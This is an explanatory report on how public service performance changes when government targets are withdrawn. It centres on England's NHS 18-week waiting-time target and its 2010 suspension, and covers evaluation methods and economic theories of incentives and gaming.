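# What Happens to Performance When Public Sector Targets Are Abolished

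## What is a public sector target, and what does abolishing one involve?

A public sector target is a numerical level of performance that a government requires of a service, with a consequence for falling short. Governments have set targets for how long patients wait for an operation, how many pupils reach a given grade and how quickly an ambulance arrives. The quantity measured, such as the share of patients who start treatment within 18 weeks, is the indicator. The level that separates a pass from a miss is the threshold. Much of what ministers have called abolishing targets has meant removing the threshold and the consequence while still measuring the indicator.

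Much of the evidence on what happens after targets are abolished comes from Britain, where governments set hundreds of targets and then withdrew many of them. Conservative ministers began the practice in the 1990s, but the main expansion came in 1998, when the new Labour government published its first Public Service Agreements. Hughes (2008), in *Performance Budgeting in the UK*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund, describes these as a kind of contract with the citizen, in which each department received a three-year budget and promised specified results in return. Some promises, such as cutting hospital waiting lists by 100,000, came from Labour's 1997 election manifesto. HM Treasury's *Public services for the future* (1998) put the number of targets at "over 500", while Hughes counts 600. Later spending reviews cut the list to 160, then 130, then 110, and in 2007 to 30 agreements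 that each spanned several departments. Enforcement stayed strict as the list shrank; Tony Blair set up a Delivery Unit in 2001 to chase progress, and critics called the management of hospital waiting times "targets and terror". The King's Fund, a health think tank, repeats that phrase but also notes that researchers credit the same regime with cutting English waits faster than those elsewhere in the United Kingdom between 1996 and 2006.

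Before the 2010 election, David Cameron promised to "replace Labour's bureaucratic accountability with democratic accountability", as quoted by the Institute for Government. Departments would publish what they were doing, and voters, rather than officials in London, would hold them to account. Ministers also argued that targets fixed attention on procedure. The health secretary's statement in Hansard's *NHS Operating Framework* (2010), which ended central management of the 18-week target that June, promised a focus on "quality and outcomes not processes". The Home Secretary dropped police targets the same month. Cameron later said that a "target-led agenda" had contributed to the neglect of patients at Stafford hospital. The coalition scrapped the Public Service Agreements but introduced departmental business plans. Richards, Talbot and Munro (2015), in *Targets?*, examined these plans and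 counted 95 departmental targets in 2010, an average of 453 in 2011–12 and 610 in 2013–15. The comparison is rough, since many of the later items were loose aims without a clear number, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that targets had gone.

### The parts of a target

England's rule on waiting times for planned hospital care has all the parts a target can have. The National Health Service (NHS) constitution gives patients the right to start non-emergency, consultant-led treatment within 18 weeks of a doctor's referral, unless they choose to wait or a longer wait makes clinical sense. NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data June 2026* (2026) sets out how the NHS expresses that right as a number.

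The indicator is the share of people still waiting at the end of the month who have waited no more than 18 weeks. A clock starts at referral and stops at the first treatment. It also stops if the patient declines treatment or dies, if the doctor decides against treatment, or if either chooses to watch the condition for a while. A patient with two referrals has two clocks, which is why the 7.3 million waits on the list in June 2026 belonged to about 6.2 million people.

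The threshold is 92%, which leaves an 8% tolerance for patients who put off treatment, miss appointments or would be harmed by an early start. A hospital with 10,000 people on its list can therefore have 800 waiting more than 18 weeks and still meet the target.

The NHS waiting time target has two deadlines. Each patient should wait no more than 18 weeks, and the government has set the service a deadline of March 2029 to return to meeting that limit for 92% of patients. Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target*, reports that hospitals have missed the standard for about a decade. The Health Foundation projects that, if recent trends continue, 92% of patients will wait up to 35 weeks in 2029, rather than 18.

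The consequence of missing the threshold has changed several times. In 2015 it was a fine of £150 for each patient over the tolerance, which NHS England's *Consultation on National Variation to change RTT sanctions* (2015) proposed to raise to £300. At the higher rate, the hospital with 10,000 people waiting and 900 of them past 18 weeks would owe £30,000 for that month. Now, under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27*, officials score each hospital trust from 1 to 4 on a range of metrics (35 typically apply to an acute hospital), average the scores, and use the result to sort trusts into four groups and rank them in league tables. Trusts that do badly and also have weak leadership can face formal enforcement and limits on senior managers' pay. The 18-week share is one of the scored metrics. The gap between that share and the trust's target is also listed, but only as background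 information that does not count towards the score, so the consequence is less closely tied to the threshold than it was under the fines.

NHS England also publishes the figures every month, about six weeks after the month ends, in a series that goes back to August 2007. The share was 57.2% then, 94.2% in March 2013 and 65.8% in June 2026.

### Degrees of withdrawal

Governments can remove these parts one at a time. Withdrawal here means removing any of them, and abolition means removing the threshold and the consequence together. The waiting-time rules have undergone nearly every degree of withdrawal.

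The mildest change to a target is to lower its threshold. In *Surgery*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Karin Smyth (2026) restated the commitment to 92% by 2029 alongside an interim target of 65% for March 2026. NHS England's figure for that month was 65.3%, which met the interim target but was almost 27 percentage points short of 92%. The share had risen from 62.6% in February, the largest monthly rise between March 2025 and June 2026. We can't tell from the share alone whether hospitals treated more people to meet the deadline or removed out-of-date entries from their lists.

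A government can also keep a target's threshold but remove the penalty for missing it. In *Hospitals*, another ministerial answer, Steve Barclay (2018) explained that since April 2016 the NHS had suspended the 18-week fines for any hospital that took money from a national support fund and met certain conditions. The 92% standard stayed in place, so the change affected hospital finances but was not visible in the NHS constitution.

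Stopping publication removes the pressure that parents, patients and newspapers exert. The Welsh government did this when it abolished school league tables. Pupils still sat exams and the results still existed, so researchers could later study the effect of the change.

Ending data collection makes it impossible to track performance on that measure after a target is abolished. Until September 2015, English hospitals reported two versions of the waiting times of patients they had admitted. The adjusted version paused the clock for patients who had turned down at least two reasonable dates. NHS England stopped requiring it from October 2015, so nobody can now say whether adjusted waits got better or worse after that. The loss was small in this case because hospitals kept reporting the unadjusted version. But where a government scraps the only measure of something along with its target, nobody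 can know the effect of the decision, and it is easy to mistake the missing data for an absence of harm.

The last form is replacement. Before 2015 the 18-week right had three standards: 90% for patients whose treatment that month involved admission, 95% for those whose wait ended without admission, and 92% for those still waiting. In *Making waiting time standards work for patients* (2015), Bruce Keogh, then medical director of NHS England, argued that the first two worked against patients because they counted only people whose wait ended in the month. If a hospital gave a free slot to someone who had waited 30 weeks instead of someone who had waited 10, its score fell. Leaving the first person on the list did not lower its score under either standard. NHS England accepted the advice and abolished both, leaving the 92% standard as the sole measure.

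This is about as complete an abolition as the waiting-time record contains, but it was still partial. For a while the two standards stayed in hospital contracts with a clause stating that there would be "no consequence, financial or otherwise" for missing them. Hospitals went on submitting the unadjusted figures. The proposal to double the fine on the remaining standard was explicitly meant to keep the total value of the fines roughly the same. A study of waits before and after 2015 would therefore measure the effect of moving pressure from two indicators to a third, and would reveal little about the effect of removing pressure altogether. Most of the decisions that politicians have described as scrapping targets were similarly partial, so the first step in studying any of them is to establish which parts were removed.

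### Two ways of measuring the effect

Suppose a region drops a target and its performance falls. Performance might have fallen anyway, so researchers need to estimate what would have happened had the target stayed. They often use one of two methods. The invented numbers below give the percentage of patients treated on time in two regions. Region A drops its target at the end of year 4, and region B keeps it.

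| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 80 | 81 | 82 | 83 | 80 | 79 | 78 |
| Region B | 72 | 73 | 74 | 75 | 75 | 74 | 73 |

An interrupted time series uses region A alone. It projects the earlier trend forward and compares the projection with what happened. Region A had been gaining one point a year, so the projection for years 5 to 7 is 84, 85 and 86. The actual figures fall short by 4, 6 and 8 points. In practice researchers fit an equation of roughly this form:

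share = a + b × year + c × (1 after withdrawal, 0 before) + d × (years since withdrawal)

Here b is the old trend of +1 point a year, c is the immediate drop of 4 points, and d is the change in the trend, −2 points a year. Years since withdrawal count from zero in year 5. The averages for the years before and after withdrawal are 81.5 and 79, a fall of 2.5 points, but this comparison leaves out the improvement that region A was on course to make.

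The projection is weak because it assumes that nothing else changed at the end of year 4. Region B's results suggest that something did, since its steady rise stopped then even though it kept its target.

A difference-in-differences comparison uses that information. Between year 4 and year 7, region A fell by 5 points and region B by 2. The difference between the two changes, a loss of 3 points, is the estimated effect of withdrawing the target. The other 5 of the 8 points that region A lost against its projection appear to be due to whatever was holding back both regions, perhaps a budget squeeze. This method also makes an assumption, that A would have changed by the same amount as B if it had kept the target. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the two regions moved together beforehand. Here they did, with each gaining a point a year.

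Changes in spending are the most common complication in judging what targets achieve. Talbot, in *Slimming down the targets*, thought the improvements under Labour probably came from both the agreements and the extra spending that arrived with them. The London School of Economics' *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* summarises the work of Gwyn Bevan, who noticed that from 2000 all four countries of the United Kingdom raised health spending at an unprecedented rate and set similar goals, while performance was transformed only in England. Extra money alone therefore cannot explain the difference. But England also ran its health service differently in general, so the comparison reflects the whole English model of governance, including targets. Other reforms that start in the same year cause the same problem, and statistical methods cannot separate the effects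 of two policies that always arrive together.

The pandemic distorts a projected trend even more. England's 18-week share fell from 86.3% in March 2019 to 64.4% in March 2021, and a projection from the earlier years would lead us to attribute the whole fall to any rule that changed in between. A comparison region helps only if the virus disrupted both places about equally. Smaller shocks matter too. Hughes describes a target for pupil absence that the government seemed on course to meet until a bad winter of flu made 2005–06 "essentially a 'lost year'" for judging progress.

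### Recorded quality and real quality

Recorded quality, meaning quality as it appears in the data, can also change when care does not. In February 2024 NHS England told hospitals to stop reporting community services in the 18-week figures. The change was due to remove about 43,000 waits from the list, and it cut the count of people waiting over a year by roughly 4,400. Missing data can have a similar effect. When Medway, a hospital trust with long waits, failed to report in the autumn of 2015, its absence raised the national share of patients who had waited no more than 18 weeks by a quarter of a point. England was then passing the 92% threshold by about half a point.

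These were changes in record-keeping, whereas gaming, which means improving the indicator without improving the service it stands for, is a response to the target itself. Keogh found some evidence of gaming among ambulance services, which had to reach the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Rushing to meet this standard, call handlers wrongly classed many non-urgent calls as urgent, and crews sent to them were then unavailable for people whose lives were in danger. The Institute for Government's *Using targets to improve public services* describes a starker case, in which the government kept its promise of 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by the end of April 2020 only by encouraging tests of low-priority cases and changing what counted as a test.

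Gaming makes the effect of abolishing a target hard to measure. A hospital might record 95 of every 100 patients as treated on time when the true number is 90. Once the target is abolished, staff no longer have a reason to misreport, and the recorded number falls to 90 although no patient waits any longer. Something similar happens if nurses keep carrying out a check but stop filling in the form that used to earn the hospital credit for it. In both cases recorded performance falls but patients' care does not get worse, so studies that rely on records kept under the target tend to overstate the harm of abolishing it. The best protection is a measure that staff under the target do not produce themselves, such as death registrations, patient surveys, or externally marked exams.

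## Why might performance fall, hold or improve once a target goes?

It would be hard to predict how a service's performance will change, if at all, when a government abolishes a target, even with a perfect measure of quality. If a hospital waiting-time target goes, waits might lengthen because managers stop pushing. They might stay short because staff keep the booking system they built to meet the target, or grow longer than ever because the target weakened the staff's own sense of duty. Or waits might lengthen while the rest of the hospital improves. Economists and public administration scholars have proposed a mechanism for each outcome and have tested some of these mechanisms.

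### Consequences that buy effort

The standard economic prediction is that performance falls when a target is removed. Economists treat a ministry as a principal that wants work done and a hospital as the agent that does it, and the principal can't see how hard the agent is trying. In *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Holmstrom (1979) assumed that effort produces what the principal wants but that the agent dislikes supplying it. The principal therefore ties a reward or penalty to something it can see. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016), written for the prize that Holmstrom shared with Oliver Hart, includes public authorities and suppliers of public services among the pairs that fit the model.

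In a simple version, let m be the effort that the agent supplies unprompted and s the strength of the consequence, meaning the reward for each further unit of measured output. Suppose that going beyond m costs the agent (effort − m)²/2, so that each extra unit is harder than the last. The agent stops where the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives

effort = m + s

If the ministry abolishes the consequence, its strength s falls to zero and effort drops back to m, the level without it. The stronger the consequence was, the larger the drop. A sensible ministry keeps the consequence weak where luck strongly affects the indicator, because staff dislike carrying the risk. If a unit of output is worth 1 to the ministry, the best strength is s = 1/(1 + rσ²), where r is the staff's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the luck. This gives a strength of 1 when there is no luck and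 a quarter when rσ² = 3, so abolition reduces effort by only a quarter as much in the second case.

There is good evidence that attaching consequences to performance increases effort. The Academy cites Edward Lazear's study of an auto-glass company, where output per worker rose 44% after a switch from fixed pay to piece rates. About half of the rise came from the average worker producing more, and half from the company attracting more productive workers. English ambulance services provide a public sector example. Their eight-minute response standard had carried a threshold of 75% since 1996, yet in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that even the worst reached nearly 70% after the standard became a key part of each service's published star rating in 2002–03. The threshold had stayed the same while the consequences of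 missing it had changed, though some of the gain came from how response times were recorded.

A comparison with Scotland gives a firmer estimate. Scotland had the same kind of health service, but after 2000 it set softer waiting-time goals than England and, unlike England, did not threaten managers' jobs over them. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, applied difference-in-differences to quarterly figures from 1997/98 to 2003/04. They estimated that the English regime cut the numbers waiting over six months by about 20% and over a year by nearly 60%. However, all of this evidence is about introducing consequences for missed targets. The simple model assumes that removing them would reverse the effect, and the other accounts give reasons why it might not.

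### Changes that outlast the target

Some improvements take much more effort to start than to continue. A clinic that wants to reach pregnant women earlier has to work out how to find them, try several methods and persuade reluctant staff to change their habits. Once it has done that, continuing may be easier than reverting. A temporary incentive that compensates for the initial work could then produce a permanent change. But if staff thought the new practice was hardly worth doing, they would drop it as soon as the money stopped.

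Celhay, Gertler and colleagues (2017) recognised in *Nudging Medical Providers to Adopt and Sustain Better Quality Care Practices* that removing an incentive can distinguish these two situations. They ran a randomised trial with Plan Nacer, an Argentine programme that insures pregnant women and children who have no other cover. For eight months, some clinics received triple the usual fee for a first prenatal visit before the 13th week of pregnancy, and knew from the start that the increase was temporary. In these clinics, 42% of women started care that early, compared with 31% in the others. The gap lasted for at least 24 months after the fee returned to normal.

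The clinics had also changed how they worked. Some arranged with local pharmacies to keep track of women who stopped buying contraceptive pills, and others talked to mothers who came to collect free milk. This outreach doubled and stayed higher for at least 15 months after the extra payments ended. Birth weight did not improve, probably because the women easiest to persuade were at low risk anyway.

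Conditions in Argentina favoured a lasting effect. Clinic directors already ranked early care among their highest priorities, and the programme reimbursed outreach at more than it cost. When the premium ended, clinics still received the ordinary fee. The trial is good evidence that a target can help people overcome an obstacle to something they already wanted to do. It is weaker evidence about work that staff regard as pointless, which is how many doctors and police officers have described the paperwork around their targets.

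### Motivation that a penalty displaces

Performance could also end up worse than if the target had never existed. This could happen through crowding out, in which a payment or penalty displaces people's willingness to do something for its own sake. In the equation above, the consequence s would add effort while m shrank, and removing s would leave only the smaller m.

The best-known experiment on this is about parents. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents were late a teacher had to wait with the child. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. That was less than a babysitter earned in an hour. At the start of week 17 those centres withdrew the fine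 without explanation. These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled at the day-care centres that introduced a fine, and did not fall when the fine ended. After adjusting for their starting levels, these centres finished with about 12 more late pick-ups a week than the four centres without a fine.

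Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is about norms. Parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. After the fine ended, it was still a service, but a free one. The second is about information. Parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a small charge. Hospital managers could learn something similar if they miss a target, keep their jobs and conclude that the ministry was bluffing. In that case, the lasting damage would have nothing to do with professional pride.

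Gneezy and Rustichini's day-care finding has been hard to reproduce in other settings. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less if there was a fine, and there was no sign of the shift in moral attitudes that the norms explanation requires. This doesn't refute the original study, because people may not behave as they say they would. But the original covered only ten centres in one city, used a very small fine and tracked lateness for only four weeks after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

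Parents collecting children are also very different from nurses or police officers. Bevan and Hood cite Julian Le Grand, who argues that targets can turn "knights" into "knaves" by rewarding those who produce the right numbers, even if they neglect other work to do so. A closer test of that claim comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where researchers measured health workers' motivation after payments ended.

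### Work that the target leaves out

Abolition could also improve a service, because the target may have drawn effort away from other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) sets out the theory with the example of a teacher who has to teach basic skills, which tests can measure, and also encourage curiosity and clear thinking, which they can't.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a teacher on a fixed salary will work, say, 40 hours a week and divide them however the school asks. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, a teacher who responds only to the bonus will spend every hour on basic skills, because encouraging curiosity earns nothing extra. The teacher may now work 45 hours, but none of them go to curiosity. If pupils need both, the bonus leaves the school worse off. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that where the unmeasured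 task is essential, the best contract has no performance pay, even if the other task is measured well and the worker doesn't mind risk.

An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by weakening the reward for tasks that compete with it. If nobody can measure the neglected task, only the second option is available, and abolishing a target is one way to do that. This holds only if the tasks compete for time. If teaching pupils to read well makes it easier to teach them to think, a reward for reading helps both, so removing it hurts both.

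Bevan and Hood describe a case where the tasks did compete. A large English hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, which is probably an underestimate. If such a target were abolished, an evaluation that measured only waits for new appointments would show a deterioration but would not count the patients who kept their sight because their follow-ups were no longer delayed.

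The economist Charles Goodhart gave the general problem its name after British governments tried to control inflation through money supply targets. Goodhart's law, as Bevan and Hood quote it, is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it". They illustrate it with Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. Statistical monitoring of deaths, run on the historical data, would have identified Shipman in 1988, but they think that if he had known about the monitoring, he would have kept the number of deaths below the alarm level. After a target is abolished, an indicator may become informative again because people have no reason to manage it, which would make the later figures more trustworthy than those from the target's last years.

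### Thresholds, ratchets and other gaming

Bevan and Hood take three types of gaming from the history of Soviet planning, and *Gaming in targetworld* (Hood, 2006) finds signs of all three across British public services.

A threshold effect is a crowding of performance around the required level. Services below that level have a reason to improve, while those above it have a reason to let performance slip, since exceeding it brings no reward. The investigators found a spike in recorded ambulance response times just under eight minutes, where accurate records would have shown a smooth decline. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times.

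A ratchet effect occurs when next year's target is based on this year's result. A manager who expects to stay in the job has a reason to beat the target by a little but not by a lot, because a large success becomes next year's minimum, as Soviet factory directors well understood. It is hard to prevent both the ratchet and crowding around the threshold, because a single national threshold avoids the ratchet but encourages crowding, while tailoring the threshold to each service's past results does the reverse.

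Output distortion means reaching the target at the expense of things it doesn't measure, as the eye hospital did. Emergency departments in England had to deal with patients within four hours, and doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials were measuring. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Officially, hospitals dealt with 96% of patients within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in a survey said that this had happened to them. Patients' memories are imperfect, but the gap is large. Researchers have also observed gaming of emergency time limits in New Zealand.

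### One hundred emergency patients

A hypothetical emergency department has a four-hour rule and 100 patients. Eighty stay an average of two and a half hours, and none of them stays longer than three and a half. Ten stay 4 hours 10 minutes, and the other ten stay six hours. Compliance is 80% and the mean stay is 181 minutes.

Staff now move the ten patients at 4 hours 10 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Compliance jumps 10 percentage points, to 90%. The mean falls by 2 minutes, because ten patients saved 20 minutes each and the total is spread over 100 people. What happens when the government removes the rule depends on how staff met it:

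| How staff met the rule | Compliance after removal | Mean stay after removal |
|---|---|---|
| They discharged or admitted the ten patients 20 minutes sooner | Falls from 90% to 80% | Rises 2 minutes, from 179 to 181 |
| They wrote down 3h50 for patients who left at 4h10 | Falls from 90% to 80% | Recorded mean rises 2 minutes; the real one stays at 181 |
| They hurried the ten, and the six-hour patients waited another 30 minutes | Falls from 90% to 80% | Falls 1 minute, from 182 to 181 |
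| They sped up the ten patients' blood tests, and kept doing so | Stays at 90% | Stays at 179 |

In three of the four cases, compliance drops by the same 10 percentage points, while the mean stay rises by 2 minutes, does not change or falls by 1 minute. Patients can also be worse off without any change in compliance. If the 80 quicker patients each stayed 20 minutes longer after the rule was dropped, the mean would rise by 16 minutes, but all of them would still leave within four hours.

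### What to look for after abolition

Each account leaves its own trace, and most of the traces lie outside the indicator itself.

| Account | The indicator after abolition | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The consequence bought effort | Falls back towards its level before the target, and furthest where the consequence was strongest | Independent measures of the same work get worse too |
| The target left lasting routines | Stays close to its level under the target | Staff still use the new methods or equipment |
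| The target displaced motivation | Falls below its level before the target and stays there | Staff report less commitment than similar staff who never had the target |
| The target drew effort from other work | Falls | Neglected work improves |
| Staff gamed the target | Falls, and the bunching at the threshold disappears | Independent measures of the same work barely change |

Several of these explanations can apply to one service at once. A hospital may keep its new booking system, stop altering its records and put less pressure on surgeons, and the indicator will show only the combined effect.

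Publishing results also puts pressure on hospitals, so a government that ends the fines but keeps publishing has lowered s without bringing it to zero. A small fall in performance, or none, would then be consistent with the simplest economic account. To find out whether the routines had lasted on their own, the government would have to stop publishing as well.

To tell displaced motivation from an ordinary loss of effort, researchers need data from before the target began. Suppose a clinic carried out a check on 60% of patients before a target, 85% under it and 70% afterwards. Researchers whose data start in the target years would see only the 15-point fall, and couldn't tell whether the clinic had kept some of its gain or lost more than it gained. The earlier figure shows that the clinic is still 10 points above where it started, so displaced motivation looks unlikely unless the whole country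 was improving by that much anyway.

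## What happened to waits for planned care when targets were suspended?

Waits for planned hospital care in England were long before the government introduced tough targets. The King's Fund's *The waiting game* reports that in 1998 more than 380,000 people had waited over six months for a hospital bed, and 68,000 had waited over a year. Half of those on the list waited 15.2 weeks or more. A patients' charter had promised maximum waits since 1991, but there was little enforcement. From 2000 ministers cut the maximum wait for admission in steps, from 18 months to six by the end of 2005, and could dismiss managers who missed it. In 2004 they set a limit of 18 weeks from a family doctor's referral to treatment, which hospitals met in 2008.

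By June 2010 hospitals were treating about 90% of admitted patients within 18 weeks, only just meeting the 90% threshold. They were treating 98% of other patients within that time, against a threshold of 95%. The median wait for a bed had dropped to just over four weeks.

### How much of the improvement came from targets

After finding fewer long waits in England than in Scotland, Propper, Sutton and colleagues studied the whole range of waits in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008). They used the records of patients who joined waiting lists between 1997/98 and 2003/04, and counted the days from the decision to admit to admission. They estimated that the English regime shortened the average wait by 13 days and the 90th percentile, the wait that one patient in ten exceeds, by 55 days. The median did not change, and the shortest waits grew by about a day.

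Most of those 55 days came from longer waits in Scotland. Measured against the trend the two countries shared, the 90th-percentile wait after 2000 rose by about 48 days in Scotland and fell by about 7 in England. If English waits would otherwise have followed Scotland's, the targets mainly kept waits in England from getting longer. That assumption is more plausible because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar course to Scotland's. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales instead and also found that targets cut waits.

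The gains don't seem to have come from neglecting other patients. Propper and colleagues found that planned admissions rose by 11%, with no change in emergency admissions or in how long planned patients stayed. They found no sign that hospitals pushed urgent cases down the list, and death rates did not worsen. Hospitals did manipulate their lists to some extent. The target covered only an "active" list, and a hospital could move a patient who was unfit or unavailable to a deferred list, or remove the patient. A later study by Elkomy and Cookson, which OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* summarises, found a drawback that these measures did not capture. Across 161 English hospital trusts, shorter average waits were associated with more readmissions within 28 days, perhaps because some hospitals sent patients home too early to free beds. Shorter waits were also associated with larger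 patient-reported health gains.

The comparison with Scotland stops in early 2004, before the 18-week limit that ministers later suspended came into force. It is therefore good evidence about the earlier admission targets but only indirect evidence about the 18-week limit.

### What ministers removed in June 2010

On 21 June 2010 David Nicholson, the chief executive of the NHS, wrote to the heads of every NHS trust in England to announce the Department of Health's *Revision to the Operating Framework for the NHS in England 2010/11* (2010). Under the revision, the department stopped managing hospitals' performance against the 18-week target "with immediate effect". Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, announced the change to Parliament the same day.

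Much of the 18-week target survived. Gooroo's *The new Operating Framework and 18 week waits*, a post on a blog about NHS waiting lists, reports that many journalists thought the target had gone, although the Framework kept patients' rights under the NHS constitution and the legal requirements that went with them. Hospitals still had to report their waits every month, and the department still published them. The 18 weeks also remained in hospitals' contracts with the local bodies that paid them, so a local payer could in theory impose a fine. But ministers withdrew the consequence that had mattered most, pressure from the centre on managers.

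Ministers believed that long waits had been dealt with, and that patients and family doctors could keep waits short by choosing between hospitals. Chris Ham, chief executive of The King's Fund (2010), responded that it remained to be seen whether patients' rights and published data were enough to stop waits "creeping back up". Chaand Nagpaul, a negotiator for family doctors, was more critical, and saw a "complete incongruence" in scrapping a target that was still a constitutional right (quoted by Alisdair Stirling in *Pulse*).

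### The year without central enforcement

The King's Fund set up a tracker to answer Ham's question, with June 2010 as its baseline. Its first results, that December, showed only small changes. The share of people on the list who had waited over 18 weeks had risen since June but stayed within the range of the year before. Between August and September the median wait rose from 8.6 to 9.1 weeks for admitted patients and from 4.4 to 4.7 weeks for other patients. Both medians usually peak in January, with a smaller peak in September, so the rise could have been seasonal. Straight Statistics' *Waiting times raise the political temperature*, written around the turn of the year, also concluded that it was too soon to see a change.

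Medical Xpress' *Has suspending targets changed waiting times?* (2011) reports a March 2011 analysis in the *British Medical Journal* by John Appleby, the King's Fund's chief economist, who called the results mixed. Waits in December 2010 were shorter than in November, and the median wait for a diagnostic test had risen back to its December 2007 level, though largely for seasonal reasons. But the share of patients still waiting over 18 weeks had risen by more than the season would predict. Appleby described the suspension as "an interesting experiment" in whether choice and legal rights could replace targets.

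Others read the same months very differently. Stirling reported *Pulse*'s finding that waits had "jumped by a quarter" since ministers dropped the targets. Findlay (2011), in *Is the 18-week target about to blow?*, saw "the merest suggestion of an uptick", which the coldest December for 100 years could explain. New Statesman (2011) concluded from a King's Fund report that April that 15% of patients were waiting over 18 weeks, the highest share since April 2008, and that the season could not account for this. The 15% can't cover everyone on the waiting list, since the official share for that March was 10.5%. It probably refers to patients admitted that month, many of whom had already waited more than 18 weeks.

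By July *The Guardian* was reporting that the number of cases over the limit had soared by a third, a headline that Findlay (2011) treated with some irony in *Latest on RTT waiting times*. When few patients miss a limit, a small rise in their share is a large proportional increase. If the share waiting over 18 weeks goes from 9% to 12%, for example, it has risen by a third, but 88% of patients are still within the limit.

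Comparing the same month in different years is the simplest way to avoid seasonal differences. These figures cover people still waiting and come from NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data* (2026). The fourth column gives the wait that 8% of people on the list had exceeded.

| Month | Within 18 weeks | Median wait (weeks) | 92nd percentile (weeks) | State of the target |
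|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | 87.2% | 5.6 | 23.3 | Central enforcement |
| March 2010 | 91.1% | 5.2 | 18.9 | Central enforcement |
| March 2011 | 89.5% | 5.5 | 20.7 | Enforcement suspended |
| March 2012 | 93.2% | 5.2 | 17.0 | Government has reaffirmed the target |
| March 2013 | 94.2% | 5.5 | 16.6 | New 92% standard in force |
| March 2015 | 92.9% | 5.6 | 17.2 | New 92% standard in force |
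| March 2016 | 91.1% | 6.4 | 18.5 | 92% standard is the only one left |
| March 2019 | 86.3% | 6.9 | 22.3 | 92% standard, with many fines suspended |

Nine months after the suspension, the share of waits within 18 weeks was 1.6 percentage points lower than a year earlier. On a list of about 2.5 million, that is roughly 40,000 more waits over the limit. This is the more sensible estimate of the loss, because the King's Fund's tracker showed the share of long waits almost flat from April 2009 to June 2010. If the previous year's gain had continued, the share within 18 weeks would have reached 95%, and the shortfall would be 5.5 points.

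Even that may not all be due to the suspension. A hard winter could have caused some of it, and in The King's Fund's *Hospital waiting times highest for three years* Appleby linked rising waits to the start of a financial squeeze. But Appleby expected budgets to tighten from April 2011, so if money were the cause, the following year should have been worse. Instead, the share had risen by 3.7 points by March 2012, so the timing fits enforcement better than money.

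Changes in record-keeping are harder to rule out. Propper and colleagues had found hospitals taking patients off their lists under pressure from targets, so part of the fall and the recovery could be due to hospitals stopping this practice in 2010 and resuming it later.

My reading would be that suspension cost something, probably a point or two on the indicator, and that the loss was reversible.

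The suspension was also a mild test of abolishing targets, because managers lost their harshest overseer for about a year while the law and contracts stayed the same and the monthly figures continued.

### Enforcement returns with a different measure

The government changed course in June 2011. In its reply to the Future Forum, the panel it had set up to rescue its troubled health bill, it reaffirmed the NHS constitution, including the 18-week limit on waits. Straight Statistics' *The perverse results of the 18-week wait*, published that month, reports that hospitals once again risked substantial fines if they missed the target.

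Restoring the old measures had a drawback, because they rewarded hospitals for leaving long-waiters on the list, as Bruce Keogh later argued. In the article's example, the board of Portsmouth's hospitals decided in spring 2011 to clear its backlog of 1,319 patients past 18 weeks, and its score on the 90% target for admitted patients got worse. If all 1,319 needed admission, Portsmouth would have had to treat nine short-waiters for each of them, or 11,871 in all, to stay at 90%. Rob Findlay, whose data the article uses, calculated that a hospital could meet six of the eight waiting measures in common use by refusing to treat anyone past 18 weeks. Only about a quarter of hospital boards saw figures on patients who were still waiting.

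In 2012 the government added the 92% standard, which covers those patients. Full Fact's *NHS waiting times* (June 2015) found that the NHS had met it every month since. The 92nd percentile wait was 16.6 weeks in March 2013, more than two weeks shorter than in March 2010, when Labour's enforcement was at full strength. Most of that improvement had come by March 2012, about when the standard began, so the return of enforcement probably caused much of it.

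Treating long-waiters now conflicted with the older standards. In August 2014 the government announced that hospitals would treat more long-waiters that autumn and would miss the 90% standard as a result. They missed it in ten of the twelve months to April 2015, but they were already missing it at the time of the announcement, so the plan explains only part of the failure. When NHS England dropped both older standards in 2015, Nigel Edwards of the Nuffield Trust, another health think tank, said that focusing on people still waiting "makes perfect sense".

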